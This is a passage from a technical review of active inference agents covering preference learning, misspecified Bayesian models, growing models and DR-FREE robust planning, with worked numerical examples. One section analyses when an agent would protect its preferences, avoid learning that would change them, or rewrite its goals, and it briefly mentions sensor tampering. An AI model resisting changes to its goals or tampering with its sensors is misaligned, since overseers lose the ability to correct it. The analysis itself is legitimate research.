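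| Equally | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.241 | 0.548 |
| Copies 0.8 to both, then rescales | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.111 | 1.136 | 0.443 |
| By how often each has happened | 0.799 | 0.001 | 0.2 | 0.549 | 3.198 |

In the first two rows the agent prefers the dangerous heater because of the matching described earlier. C gives both kinds of warmth the same probability, so a plan that produces both matches C better than a plan that produces only one. Nobody changed the goal, and the agent's new model is more accurate than the old one.

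Dividing the preference in proportion to past frequency gives the right answer here, but only because fires have been rare. If someone installs a heat pump, the agent may split "warm" into "warm from the heater" and "warm from the heat pump". The heat pump is new, so the same rule gives it almost no preference, and the agent avoids it even though the designer would welcome it. The agent can't distinguish a heat pump from a fire by frequency alone, and would need to know why the designer wanted a warm room.

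A goal about sensor readings doesn't have this problem, because a preference of 0.76 for "high" still refers to the same readings after the agent has reorganised its states. But such a goal doesn't distinguish a heated room from a burning one, and it gives the agent an incentive for the tampering described earlier.

*Gradient-Free De Novo Learning* (Friston, Parr and colleagues, 2025) takes this route with an agent that learns its states from data. The agent plays a small arcade game, with a paddle, a ball, targets and falling bombs, on a grid of 12 by 9 pixels. It starts without any states or rules, but besides the pixels it receives three signals, for reward, punishment and the position of the paddle. A goal state is any learned state that produces a reward, so no one has to divide a preference when the states change.

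The agent first watched 10,000 frames of random play to work out which signals belong together. It then learned from short games with a reward, keeping only states that lay within 32 transitions before or after a goal. After about 170 games it had found 64 goal states that could all be reached from one another. These formed an attractor, a set of states to which the agent can keep returning. With 986 states left after pruning, it earned the maximum of 11 rewards without a loss in each of the next 50 games.

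The agent's goals are again states it habitually visits, but here the reward signal determines which states become habits. The agent learned this attractor from data, while the designers supplied the distinction between reward and punishment. In the room example, such an agent would treat a fire as a goal as soon as the thermometer showed "high", unless the fire triggered a punishment signal.

Friston and colleagues also tested the reverse of splitting by merging states that gave the same predictions about reward, punishment and the paddle, which reduced about 1,037 states to about 700. The agent still avoided every loss, but a couple of times it hit unrewarded targets to keep the ball in play. The reward signal had not changed, but the agent pursued it slightly differently because its states were coarser.

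The method also restricts which goals an agent can have. Friston and colleagues think such an agent is very unlikely to learn chess, because the method looks for goals that the agent can leave and reach again, and a game of chess ends at checkmate.

### Whether an agent would protect its preferences

The standard planner has no reason to resist a change in its preferences, whether learning or a person causes it. It scores every future step against its present preferences, and its model has no variable for what those preferences will be later. An agent that prefers a warm room therefore can't take into account that it will stop heating the room if it loses that preference. When it considers spending 40 steps in the cold, it counts the cold itself but not the effect on its preferences.

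The agent would have such a reason only if its model represented its future preferences as a state, predicted how its experiences will change them, and predicted that its later actions will follow the changed preferences. The designer would also have to decide which preferences the agent uses to score those later actions.

Suppose the agent foresees that the 40 cold steps will reduce its preference from 0.8 to 0.16, and that it will then leave the heaters off. If it scores the later steps by its present preference, each has a loss of 2.110 nats, compared with 0.360 if it had kept its goal and used the faulty heater. Over 100 later steps the difference is 175 nats, which gives the agent a strong reason to avoid the cold spell or to stop itself from learning during it. If it scores each later step by the preference it will have by then, the loss is 0.675 nats per step and most of the difference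 disappears.

Scoring by the agent's later preferences could encourage it to give up its goal. If the heaters are permanently broken, a cold room has a risk of 1.609 at every step when the preference for warmth is 0.8, but only 0.174 when it is 0.16. An agent that could rewrite its preferences would therefore improve its score by lowering its preference for warmth.

Uncertainty about its preferences can also make an agent less likely to protect them. In the experiment where Sajid and colleagues had the agent learn its preferences and its observation model together, uncertainty about both made unvisited places attractive, so the agent had a reason to seek experiences that would shape its preferences.

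The closest thing to protection is in *Gradient-Free De Novo Learning*, where Friston and colleagues treat learning itself as an action. Before the agent adds a new case to its counts, it compares the expected free energy of its model with and without the new case:

G(counts) = expected cost − mutual information

The expected cost is the average surprise of the readings under the current preferences, and the mutual information is how much the readings reveal about the states. The agent is more likely to accept an update that lowers G, and a precision parameter sets how strictly it applies this test.

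We can apply this to the room agent's 20 remembered thermometer cases, with a preference of 0.893 for "high". At the start, G is 0.793. Adding a "high" reading in a warm room lowers G to 0.737, so the agent accepts the case. Adding a "low" reading in a cold room instead raises G to 0.835, because the new case makes unwelcome readings look more common. With high precision, the agent rejects this case, even though it is true and makes the thermometer's readings slightly more informative.

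In the arcade game, Friston and colleagues implemented the test more simply, by letting the agent learn only from stretches of play that contained a reward. This restricted what the agent learned about the game, while its preferences stayed fixed. If a designer applied the same kind of test to the preference counts, using the present preference for scoring, the agent could leave out the 40 cold steps and keep its preference at 0.8. But applying the test to the rest of the model could also stop the agent from learning that its heaters are broken.

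## How the agent behaves when its model is wrong

Even an agent that accepts every reading and follows Bayes' rule exactly can become certain of a wrong model. Learning can help more with some kinds of model error than with others.

### Wrong numbers, missing causes and a changing room

Suppose the agent thinks a heater works eight times in ten, when it works five times in ten. The structure of the model is right and only a probability is wrong, so the agent can correct the error by counting how often the heater works. If its belief rests on 8 remembered successes and 2 failures, 40 more tries bring its estimate down to about 0.56. If it rests on 800 successes and 200 failures, the same correction takes about 4,000 tries. Either way, the agent has to keep using the heater, because it learns nothing about it while it is off.

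Now suppose mild and freezing days are equally common, and the heater works every time on mild days but only one time in ten on freezing days. The agent's model has no variable for the weather, so after many tries it estimates a success rate of 0.55, which is correct on average but too low for mild days and too high for freezing ones. If a stove warms the room 70% of the time in any weather, an agent with a strong preference for warmth will use the stove every day. An agent whose model included the weather would use the heater on mild days and the stove on freezing ones, and its room would be warm 85% of the time. More data cannot close this gap because the model is misspecified, and it only makes the agent more confident in the 0.55 estimate.

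The room can also change after the agent has learned it. Suppose a heater worked 90 times out of 100 and then broke for good. The counting rule gives old and new cases the same weight, so after 20 failures the agent still estimates the success rate at 0.75, and the estimate falls to 0.5 only after 80 failures in total.

One remedy is to give the model a hidden state for whether the heater is working. Say that a working heater succeeds 90% of the time, a broken one never does, and a working heater has a 1% chance of breaking at each step. After three failures in a row, the agent is 92% sure that the heater is broken. It reaches this conclusion quickly because it only has to recognise a situation that the designer foresaw, without revising the probabilities in its model.

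### Settling on the least bad model

Berk showed in 1966 what happens to a Bayesian learner whose hypotheses are all false. Its belief settles on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, sketch the reason for a learner with two hypotheses. After t observations, the odds are roughly

odds for hypothesis 1 = prior odds × exp(t × (K₂ − K₁))

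where K₁ and K₂ measure how far the truth is from each hypothesis. Only the difference between them matters. Even if both hypotheses are far from the truth, the exponential carries the odds towards certainty.

Suppose the model allows a heater only two success rates, 0.2 and 0.8, and the true rate is 0.4. The divergence is 0.105 for the lower rate and 0.382 for the higher one. Each failure multiplies the odds for 0.2 by four, and each success divides them by four. In the table, the heater succeeds exactly 40% of the time and the agent starts with even odds. The last column gives the epistemic value of trying the heater once more.

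| Tries | Successes | Odds for 0.2 over 0.8 | Epistemic value of the next try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.193 nats |
| 10 | 4 | 16 | 0.045 nats |
| 20 | 8 | 256 | 0.003 nats |
| 50 | 20 | 1,048,576 | 0.0000008 nats |

After 50 tries, the agent is certain that the heater warms the room half as often as it really does, and it has no reason left to investigate. Epistemic value measures only the agent's uncertainty about which of the model's two hypotheses is true, so it leaves out the possibility that both are wrong. If a stove warms the room three times in ten, the agent will use the stove even though the heater is better. An agent that allowed every rate between 0 and 1 would have estimated the heater's rate at about 0.40 from the same 50 tries.

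If the true rate is 0.5, the two hypotheses fit equally badly and the odds between them never converge, but chance can still make those odds extreme. After 100 tries, there is a 37% probability that the agent favours one of the rates by at least a million to one, and either rate is equally likely to be the favoured one.

The agent's own figures already contain evidence that something is wrong. If the rate were 0.2, the average surprise per try would be about 0.50 nats, but over these 50 tries it is 0.78. A heater with a rate of 0.2 would succeed 20 or more times in only about one in a thousand runs of 50 tries. Bayes' rule doesn't use this evidence, because it compares the hypotheses only with each other.

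People can compare the agent's predictions with what happens, even if the agent doesn't. *Active Inference with People* (2026), which uses active inference to adapt experiments to human participants in real time, argues that researchers should monitor whether the model is adequate as the data come in. Halfway through each of two experiments, the researchers drew reliability diagrams, which compare the probabilities a model gives to events with how often the events happen. For the heater, such a diagram would show a prediction of 20% against a result of 40%. It would not reveal the missing weather variable, because that agent predicts success 55% of the time and the heater succeeds 55% of the time. Someone would have to sort the results by weather to find the problem, and they would do that only if they already suspected the weather.

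### Sound inference from a poor model

The agent that settled on 0.2 reasoned correctly from a wrong model. In *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) argue that people with an addiction may be doing the same, and that researchers should look for what is unusual in a person's model instead of measuring how far their choices fall short of the ideal.

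One example is a game in which a player gets a small offer of 9 to 35 pence and can accept it or wait for a high offer of 80 pence. With each round, the high offer becomes less likely to arrive and the small one more likely to disappear. Suppose the small offer is 20 pence, and in the next round the player has a 5% chance of getting the high offer and a 30% chance of losing everything. Waiting one round is then worth 0.05 × 80 + 0.65 × 20 = 17 pence, so the player should accept. A player who wrongly puts the chance of the high offer at 20% calculates correctly from that belief, gets 26 pence, and waits.

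In a brain-imaging experiment with this game, Schwartenbeck and colleagues estimated each participant's model from their choices. Participants who started with more confidence in their plans accepted the small offer less often and waited longer. The extension to addiction is a hypothesis, which the researchers illustrate with simulations.

They also cite theorems which imply that any behaviour a loss function can describe is optimal under some set of prior beliefs. Knowing that an agent is "Bayes-optimal" therefore gives a user very little information about how well it will do its job. Better inference won't help an agent with a poor model either. More computing power would only bring the heater agent closer to the exact Bayesian answer, which is near-certainty that the wrong rate is correct.

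### When actions choose the data

Berk's result applies when the agent's beliefs don't affect the data. Usually, though, an agent's beliefs affect its actions, and its actions affect what it observes next. Esponda and Pouzo extend the result to this case. In a Berk–Nash equilibrium, each action is the best one given the agent's beliefs, and those beliefs are the ones that best fit the data the actions produce. They prove that if the behaviour of such learners settles down, it settles on such an equilibrium.

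An agent whose model is wrong may not settle on any single action. In one example, a monopolist with no costs can charge a price of 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at a price of 2 and 2 at a price of 10. The monopolist assumes that sales equal a − b × price, and considers values of a from 33 to 40 and values of b from 3 to 3.5. The values that fit average sales at both prices are a = 42 and b = 4, both outside those ranges.

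| | Revenue at a price of 2 | Revenue at a price of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| True average | 68 | 20 |
| Predicted after always charging 2 | 68 | 100 |
| Predicted after always charging 10 | 54 to 60 | 20 |
| Predicted in equilibrium | 66.7 | 66.7 |

A monopolist who always charges 2 comes to believe that charging 10 would earn more, and one who always charges 10 comes to believe that charging 2 would. Nyarko studied a special case of this problem in 1991 and showed that no single price is stable. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which the monopolist charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36 and 10 in the other, although charging 10 earns less than a third as much.

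The monopolist keeps trying both prices, so the error doesn't come from a lack of experimentation. It can't detect the error from its average revenue either, because in equilibrium it expects 66.7 and gets exactly that. It slightly underestimates sales at the price it usually charges and greatly overestimates them at the price it rarely charges, and the two errors cancel out in the average. The loss is small in this example, about 2% of what it would earn by always charging 2.

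*Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) applies the same equilibrium to decision processes in which actions also change the state. The agent's beliefs minimise the divergence between the true and modelled transitions, with each state-action pair weighted by how often it occurs. The model therefore fits best for the states and actions that occur most often, and may fit badly for the rest.

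### A bacterium that learned what it needed

The simulated bacterium of Tschantz and colleagues shows how useful such a lopsided model can be. At each step, the bacterium senses whether it is facing towards or away from its food, then either runs forwards or tumbles, which turns it in a random direction. Its model contains no map or positions, so it has to learn only how running and tumbling affect the direction it senses. It does well if it runs when facing the food and tumbles when facing away.

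Tschantz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing actions during learning: pursuing the goal alone, seeking information alone, combining the two through expected free energy, and acting at random. They trained 300 models with each method for each length of training. To test a model, they placed a bacterium 400 units from the food and gave it 1,000 steps with no further learning. Every bacterium used expected free energy to choose actions in the tests, so any differences came from the models.

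The combined agents needed the fewest training steps to learn to reach the food. The goal-only agents hardly improved with training. After 4,000 training steps, 36% of them could not get even 50 units closer to the food, while all agents of the other three types could. Extending training to 10,000 steps made no difference.

Tschantz and colleagues examined one of the failed models. The agent wrongly believed that tumbling was more likely than running to keep it facing the food, so it never ran, an example of the "bad bootstrap" described earlier. When they gave a similarly bad model to an agent with the combined score, that agent also tumbled for about 900 steps. By then it had little left to learn about tumbling, so running became more informative. Once it ran, it quickly learned that running worked.

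Curiosity helped only because the agent's model included the truth as a possibility and the agent was still uncertain about running. Curiosity would not have helped the heater agent that was choosing between 0.2 and 0.8.

The agents that sought only information or acted at random learned the most accurate models, and the goal-only agents learned the least accurate. The combined agents learned to reach the food soonest, although their models were significantly less accurate than the best ones. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that a model can support good behaviour because it is inaccurate, not merely despite being so. Their results support the weaker claim that the combined agents learned sooner because they concentrated their experience on the transitions that mattered, with inaccuracy elsewhere as a side effect. The more accurate models also led to the food, but the agents needed more experience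 to learn them. The stronger claim also depends partly on counting the preference for food as a false belief, which doesn't apply to an agent that keeps its goal separate from its beliefs.

### Outside the conditions of learning

The goal-only agents were the best of the four types at predicting the results of their own chosen actions, but they did worse when the actions were random. This matters if something forces the agent off its usual path or if the designer changes the goal. When Tschantz and colleagues reversed the preference before training, so that the bacterium sought to leave the food, the goal-directed agents learned most about running away from it. They did not reverse the preference after training, but an agent in that position would have to rely on the part of its model it had learned least about.

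Such an agent may recover. It has few remembered cases of running away from the food, so its uncertainty about that action is high and epistemic value gives it a reason to investigate. It will make mistakes while learning, which may be acceptable for a simulated bacterium but unacceptable for a vehicle. Recovery is less likely if the environment changes where the agent has the most experience. If running towards the food stopped working, thousands of old cases would outweigh the new ones, and the agent's low uncertainty about that action would give it little reason to investigate.

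Sajid and colleagues tested this kind of change in their three-by-three frozen lake, with the frisbee and the hole on squares 6 and 8. In one version, the two swapped places five times in 500 episodes. An agent scored 100 for reaching the frisbee and nothing for falling into the hole. The table gives average scores over 200 runs. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of each action in each square without a model of the lake.

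| Agent | Frisbee stays put | Frisbee and hole swap |
|---|---|---|
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Q-learning, constant exploration | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Q-learning, declining exploration | 80.4 | 65.1 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

After the first swap, the reinforcement learning agents did badly for about 40 episodes, while the active inference agent recovered after one. It lost five of 500 episodes, which accounts for the entire one-point drop in its score.

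This is because the model that Sajid and colleagues supplied contained a hidden variable with two values, one for each arrangement of the frisbee and the hole, so the agent only had to infer which arrangement it was in. The reinforcement learning agents had no such variable and had to unlearn the old arrangement. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian reinforcement learning agent with additional design choices might do as well. The comparison therefore shows the value of foreseeing a change more than an advantage of active inference. Sajid and colleagues never moved the frisbee to a third square, a position the model did not allow for.

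The agent without preferences reached the frisbee half the time, because it learned just as much about the arrangement of the frisbee and the hole by falling into the hole. Sajid and colleagues expect such an agent to stop acting with purpose in a lake that never changes, because it soon has nothing left to learn.

### A wrong tilt

The studies of the bacterium and the lake are more than five years old, and both used tiny, hand-written models. Li, Jafari and Matta (2026) tested learned models under changed physics in *Benchmarking Generative Trajectory Models for Active-Inference Control*. In their simulation, a pusher has to move a ball up a sloping board, around an obstacle and into a goal area. The board can tilt sideways by 15 degrees in either direction. Four types of neural network learned the task from successful demonstrations and from 65,195 short trials of other actions.

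In the first experiment, Li and colleagues told each network the tilt. The best network was a diffusion model, which builds a plan by gradually removing noise from random numbers. It succeeded in 81 of 90 episodes. When they gave it the wrong tilt, its success rate fell from 90% to about 10%. What the network had learned was unchanged, so the wrong belief about the tilt alone caused the drop.

Predictive accuracy did not guarantee good control either. A second network, a conditional variational autoencoder, predicted the ball's position six steps ahead with an error of 15.3 millimetres, compared with 14.3 for the diffusion model, but succeeded in only 49 of the 90 episodes. The bacterium, by contrast, did well with an inaccurate model, so a designer can't judge a model by its average prediction error alone.

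The second experiment tested whether an agent could detect an unannounced change of tilt. The agent kept its learned model fixed and updated its belief about which of three known tilts it faced, using a rule for how the tilt could switch. It reached the right belief faster with the diffusion model than with the other three original networks. Extra training on demonstrations of recovery made the agent faster still and kept its belief accurate afterwards.

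Li and colleagues used recordings of actions and observations, so the updated belief never had to guide the pusher. Their results show that a wrong belief ruins control and that the belief can be corrected, but they don't show that the correction would come in time to save the ball. The true tilt was also always one of the three on the agent's list. If the tilt were 7 degrees, every option on the list would be wrong, as both rates were for the heater agent, although the switching rule would keep this agent from becoming quite so certain. A designer who expects conditions outside the list could have the agent plan for the worst of many models instead of trusting the most probable one.

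### Models that grow

The agent can also extend the list itself. *AXIOM* (2025) describes an agent that learns simple video games from the screen within 10,000 steps and adds to its model as it plays. One part of the model divides the screen into objects, a second sorts the objects into types by colour and shape, a third describes how they move, and a fourth describes how they interact. Each part is made up of components, such as one for each type of object.

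When a new observation y arrives, the agent finds the existing component that makes it most probable. It adds a new component if

ln p(y | best existing component) < ln p₀(y) + ln α

where p₀ is the probability of the observation under a blank component that has not learned anything, and α sets how readily the model grows. The rule supplies part of what the heater agent lacked, because it compares the best available explanation with having no specific explanation at all.

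Suppose the room agent has a component for "warm" centred on 21°, with a standard deviation of 1°. The blank component is centred on 18° with a standard deviation of 5°, and α is 0.1. The agent creates a new state only for readings above about 24°. If a fault heats the room to 23.5°, the agent classifies the reading as "warm". Raising α to 1 lowers the limit to about 23°, so the agent would create a new state for this fault, but it would also create more new states from ordinary noise.

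A fire that left the thermometer at 21° would cause no surprise, so the model would not grow. A gradual change can also go unnoticed, because the agent adjusts a component to fit each reading it assigns to it. A slow rise in temperature can therefore shift the "warm" component upwards without ever crossing the limit. The model can also hold at most 32 types of object.

The researchers tested the agent by changing the appearance of ten games after 5,000 steps. When squares became circles and triangles, the agent assigned the new shapes to its existing types and kept playing without much trouble. When the colours changed, it often treated familiar objects as new ones. Its score dropped while it relearned how they behaved, then recovered quickly.

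In *Explode*, a game about catching bombs, the colour change caused a less visible error. The agent created new types for the player, now blue, and for the bombs, now pink. But the enemy that drops the bombs had turned yellow, and the agent assigned it to the type it had learned for the player, because that type fitted well enough that the rule did not create a new one. An agent that adds types for unfamiliar objects can therefore still fail to detect that a familiar appearance now belongs to an object with a different role.

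The researchers could correct this by telling the agent to ignore colour when identifying objects, because people can understand what the parts of the model stand for. But they had to know that colour had become unreliable. The correction made no difference in games such as *Hunt*, where rewards and obstacles have the same shape.

Growth gave the agent no clear advantage in these tests. Of the two reinforcement learning methods compared, DreamerV3 performed as well after the change of shape and only sometimes dipped after the change of colour, while BBF seemed unaffected by either. The researchers suggest that BBF had not yet learned enough by step 5,000 for the change to matter. The tests changed only appearance, so they don't show how the agent would cope if the rules changed, for example if catching a bomb began to reduce the score.

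Every 500 frames the agent also looks for pairs of interaction components it can merge. Merging lets it generalise from single events. In *Gold*, where the player collects coins and avoids dogs, the average score was 190 with merging and 45 without. But the agent tests each merger on data it generates from its own model, not on new data from the game, so the test will not reveal an error the model already makes about an interaction.

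Merging also changes what the agent expects to learn from. In *Cross*, the player has to cross a road without being hit by cars. Once the agent had merged its separate experiences of moving up the screen, it no longer expected to learn much from moving up, even towards parts of the road it had never reached, but it still expected to learn from colliding with different cars. Its average score was −68, compared with −34 without merging. Without the reward for information it scored −7, the best result of any version, because it stopped trying to cross after a few collisions.

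## Planning for the worst among many models

An agent can prepare for errors in its model without finding or correcting them. It considers every model close to its own and chooses the plan whose worst case across those models is least bad. Reinforcement learning researchers have studied this kind of planning since at least 2005, according to *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). *Distributionally Robust Free Energy Principle for Decision-Making* (Shafiei, Jesawada and colleagues, 2025) brought it to active inference with a method called DR-FREE.

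### A heater that might be worse than it seems

Suppose the agent has learned that a heater warms the room 80% of the time, but the designer doesn't fully trust this figure. The designer gives the model uncertainty set a radius of 0.223 nats, so it contains every success rate whose KL divergence from 0.8 is at most that, which is the range from 0.5 to 1. The room also has a stove that warms it 70% of the time, and nobody doubts that figure.

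The table gives the risk of each option when the preference for a warm room is 0.99. It leaves out ambiguity because DR-FREE treats the state as known.

| Option | Risk under the learned model | Worst risk in the set |
|---|---|---|
| Heater | 0.429 | 1.614 |
| Stove | 0.778 | 0.778 |

An ordinary agent prefers the heater, and a robust agent prefers the stove. If the heater does work 80% of the time, the robust agent has accepted a colder room in return for protection it didn't need.

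The robust agent also has less reason to explore, because uncertainty about an action's effects counts against that action. The novelty terms described earlier have the opposite effect. DR-FREE's experiments included no reward for information, and the radius does not shrink just because the agent has tried the heater more often. An agent that always chose the action with the best worst case would never learn that the heater was fine.

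### The inner and outer steps

DR-FREE starts from a trained model P̄, which gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. It also uses a reference distribution T, which the agent's behaviour should resemble, and a cost function for states and actions. Shafiei and colleagues call T the generative model, but in their main rover tests its part about states contains only the goal, so it works like the preference distribution C. The agent solves

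min over π, max over P: KL[P, π ‖ T] + E[total cost]

subject to KL[P(s′ | s, a) ‖ P̄(s′ | s, a)] ≤ η(s, a)

Here "P, π" is the course of events that results when policy π acts in environment P. The radius η can differ between states and between actions.

The inner step finds the highest free energy that any environment in the set could produce after each action. This looks impossible, because the set contains infinitely many environments. But the KL divergence from T splits into two parts:

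KL[P ‖ T] = KL[P ‖ P̄] + E[ln(P̄ / T)]

The worst environment lies on the edge of the set, where the first part equals η. The second part is an ordinary average over P, which is much easier to maximise. Once the agent adds the cost c of the next state, the worst value of this average is

w(s, a) = min over α ≥ 0 of { α ln E[(P̄ exp(c) / T)^(1/α)] + α η }

with the average taken over P̄. The agent only has to search for one number, α, and the problem has no false minima. For the heater, with no cost added, the best α is about 2.31, which gives w = 1.391. Adding η = 0.223 gives the 1.614 in the table. The agent learns how bad the worst case is without having to identify the environment that causes it.

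The outer step turns these scores into a softmax policy:

π(a | s) ∝ T(a | s) × exp(−c(a) − η(s, a) − w(s, a))

The agent becomes less likely to choose an action as the action's own cost, radius or worst-case average rises. With no action costs and no prior habit, the robust agent in the example uses the stove 70% of the time. To plan several steps ahead, the agent starts with the last step and works back. For each state, it adds the state's cost to the best score it can still achieve.

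### A rover with a biased model

Shafiei and colleagues tested the method on small rovers in the Robotarium, a remotely accessible robotics laboratory that also provides a simulator. A rover had to cross a three-by-two-metre arena and reach a goal without hitting obstacles. The researchers trained its model on random movements, but deliberately corrupted the data by adding a tenth of the rover's previous position to each new one. Every agent had access to the cost function, which penalised closeness to obstacles.

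In simulation, the robust agent reached the goal from every starting point, with models from all three stages of training. An ordinary free energy agent with the same models and costs crashed unless the shortest path was clear. The robust agent planned only one step ahead, but letting the ordinary agent plan up to 50 steps ahead didn't help. The robust agent also coped with other arrangements of goals and obstacles, and it guided a physical rover to its destination.

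It is less clear why the ordinary agent crashed. Shafiei and colleagues say that its goal term outweighed the penalty for obstacles. Their settings are consistent with this, because one metre from the goal, a single step at full speed changes the goal term by about 160 nats but the penalty for an obstacle by at most about 8. That imbalance would be much the same with a correct model. Yet when they supplied an exact model and set the radius to zero, which makes the robust agent an ordinary one, the rover completed the task. This suggests that the bias caused the crash, and they do not reconcile the two explanations. They do acknowledge that an ordinary agent might succeed with a model or planner better suited to the task.

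### Stronger competitors

The researchers also compared DR-FREE with maximum diffusion, a reinforcement learning method in which the agent seeks reward while spreading its possible paths as widely as it can. With a suitable T and a radius of zero, DR-FREE has the same objective.

The maximum diffusion planner attempted the rover task from 12 starting points with the same biased model. When it planned two steps ahead, it reached the goal in 25% to about 40% of runs, depending on the number of samples. With a horizon of 20 steps and 50 samples, it succeeded in every run. Its success rate fell again at longer horizons, and Shafiei and colleagues think this may be because the model was wrong. Each prediction starts from the one before, so a small error can grow along the plan.

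The direct comparison used a horizon of two steps for both methods, the setting where the maximum diffusion planner did worst. That planner succeeded only when the shortest path was clear, while DR-FREE always succeeded. This shows that robustness can make up for a short horizon, but not that DR-FREE is better than a well-tuned maximum diffusion planner, which also always succeeded with the wrong model.

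A harder test used Ant, a simulated four-legged walker with 29 state variables and eight controls. The agent had to walk forwards for 1,000 steps, using a neural network trained on 10,000 examples of random movement. An episode ended early if the walker's body rose too high or sank too low, or if the simulation broke down. Over 30 runs of each method, none of the robust agent's episodes ended early, compared with 6% for the ordinary agent, 20% for maximum diffusion and 23% for NN-MPPI, a planner that samples many possible action sequences.

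The robust agent differs from the ordinary agent by about two runs. An agent that fails twice in 30 runs on average would still complete 30 without a failure about one time in eight. The rewards are stronger evidence because the robust agent's average was more than one standard deviation above every competitor's.

But the radius may also have helped the walker by giving it an extra push towards its goal. The researchers set the radius to the KL divergence between a target speed of one metre per second and the speed that the model predicted, so actions that brought the walker closer to the target speed had a smaller radius and a better score. The ordinary agent had no such term, which may explain some of the robust agent's advantage.

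### When more caution causes a crash

The rover's radius also depended on the goal. Shafiei and colleagues set it to the KL divergence between the goal distribution and the trained model's prediction, so it grew with the rover's distance from the goal. They describe this as greater confidence near the destination, but moving the goal would change every radius without changing the model's error.

They then made the radius 50% larger and removed the 100-nat cap that had limited it in the main tests. At a point just to the right of the middle obstacle, the original policy favoured driving towards the bottom of the arena. The new policy sent the rover down and to the left, straight towards the goal, and the rover hit the obstacle.

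The formula shows how this can happen. The term w, which contains the cost of collisions, can't exceed its value for the worst single outcome possible under the trained model. The term η has no upper limit. In a continuous space, an environment can move further from the trained model just by making the same bad outcome more exactly predictable, which raises the free energy without increasing the harm.

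Suppose a rover can drive towards its goal through an obstacle or around it. For driving through, the radius is 2 and w has reached its ceiling of 6. For the detour, the radius is 5 and w has reached its ceiling of 2.

| Radius multiplied by | Score for driving through | Score for the detour | Probability of driving through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + 6 = 8 | 5 + 2 = 7 | 0.27 |
| 1.5 | 3 + 6 = 9 | 7.5 + 2 = 9.5 | 0.62 |
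| 10 | 20 + 6 = 26 | 50 + 2 = 52 | Almost 1 |

The designer meant to make the agent more careful, but made it more careful only about leaving familiar territory. If both actions had the same radius, η would cancel out of the softmax and the agent would still choose by w. The problem arises because η multiplies unequal radii, which may be why removing the cap mattered. If the trained model was about as noisy as the real rover, the cap applied beyond roughly half a metre from the goal, where it would have given every action the same radius.

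The real environment was inside the original set throughout the main tests, so a larger set would contain it too. DR-FREE's guarantee can therefore hold even if the rover crashes, because it concerns the highest free energy, not the number of collisions.

Reducing the radius did much less damage. The rover still completed its task with the radius cut by 50% or 90%, even though the real environment was then sometimes outside the set. With a radius of zero, the rover sometimes failed.

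### What the set leaves out

DR-FREE takes the radius as an input. Shafiei and colleagues checked their choice of radius by comparing the trained model with the real environment, which a designer usually cannot do before using a robot. They suggest that future versions estimate the radius.

A larger radius can't cover every kind of surprise either. If the trained model gives an outcome zero probability, any environment where that outcome can happen is infinitely far from the model in KL divergence. For example, if a room agent's model rules out fire, increasing the radius won't protect the agent against one.

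The set can protect an agent against a cause missing from its model, but it can also make the agent succeed less often overall. In the previous section's example, the heater's success depends on the weather, which the agent's model leaves out. The model gives the heater a success rate of 0.55, although the rate on freezing days is only 0.1. A radius of 0.454 is just large enough for the set to include that lower rate. Suppose the agent could instead use a stove that works half the time in any weather. A robust agent, which chooses the action with the best worst case, uses the stove every day and has a warm room on 50% of days, whatever the weather. An ordinary agent uses the heater and has a warm room on 55% of days overall, but on only 10% of freezing days.

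### Learning the model and the costs

The original DR-FREE also assumes that the agent knows the costs. Jesawada, Russo and colleagues (2026) remove this assumption in *Learning-Based Robust Control*. Their agent uses neural networks to learn both the costs and the effects of its actions, and it takes T from maximum diffusion.

To allow for mistakes in the costs, they treat the running cost as part of the state, so an error in it becomes an error in predicting the next state. If the cost of an action could be wrong by up to Δ, the radius has to be at least

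η + Δ² / (2σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the assumed noise in the running cost. With σ = 1, an error of up to 1 adds 0.5 to the radius, and an error of up to 4 adds 8. The designer still has to supply Δ. If some costs are much less certain than others, the radii also become more unequal, which is the condition that made the rover crash.

After training on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, the robust agent reached its goal in 18 of 20 runs, compared with 6 for maximum diffusion, a difference too large to be due to chance. However, Jesawada and colleagues again defined the radius by distance from the desired state, so the robust agent may have benefited from an extra push towards it.

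They also trained an agent in simulation and used it on a real Franka robot arm without further tuning. The arm moved a green cube from one location to another, lifting it over an obstacle when one was in the way. The paper shows one run with the obstacle and one without, but gives no success rate for the real arm.

A separate test varied the radius in a task where the robot had to pick up and place an object among obstacles. The researchers ran five trials at each radius and scaled the average cost so that the best radius had a cost of 1.

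| Radius multiplied by | Success rate | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.87 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 1.01 |
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 5 | 80% | 1.24 |
| 100 | 60% | 9.50 |
| 1,000 | 20% | 56.8 |
| 2,000 | 0% | 148 |

A moderate radius nearly halved the cost, although the agent succeeded every time without one. As the radius grew, the agent pursued the goal more directly and collided with obstacles more often, so the rover's failure was not limited to one position in one arena. A designer has to tune the radius and can't assume a larger one is safer.

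### When the goal is the uncertain part

In all these tests the agent doubted its model of the environment but not T. Shafiei, Graciani Rodrigues and Russo (2026), in *Free-Energy Minimizing Policies Under Generative Model Ambiguity*, reverse this. Their agent knows exactly how the environment works, but T could be any distribution within a given radius of the designer's best guess T̄. When T carries the goal, the agent plans for the least favourable goal among those the designer might have meant:

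min over π, max over T: KL[P, π ‖ T] + E[cost]

subject to KL[T ‖ T̄] ≤ η(s, a)

This small change makes the inner step much harder. In DR-FREE, the constraint fixed the difficult part of the free energy at η and left an ordinary average. Here the unknown distribution T is on the right of one KL divergence and on the left of the other, so no terms cancel. The agent has to maximise a convex function, which can have several peaks.

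Suppose the best guess at the preference for a warm room is 0.8 and the radius is 0.105. The possible preferences then run from about 0.6 to 0.957. A heater that works 80% of the time has zero risk if the preference is 0.8, but its risk rises to 0.09 at the lower end of the range and 0.16 at the upper end. A search for the highest risk that starts at 0.7 and only moves toward higher risk will stop at 0.6 and miss the higher risk at 0.957.

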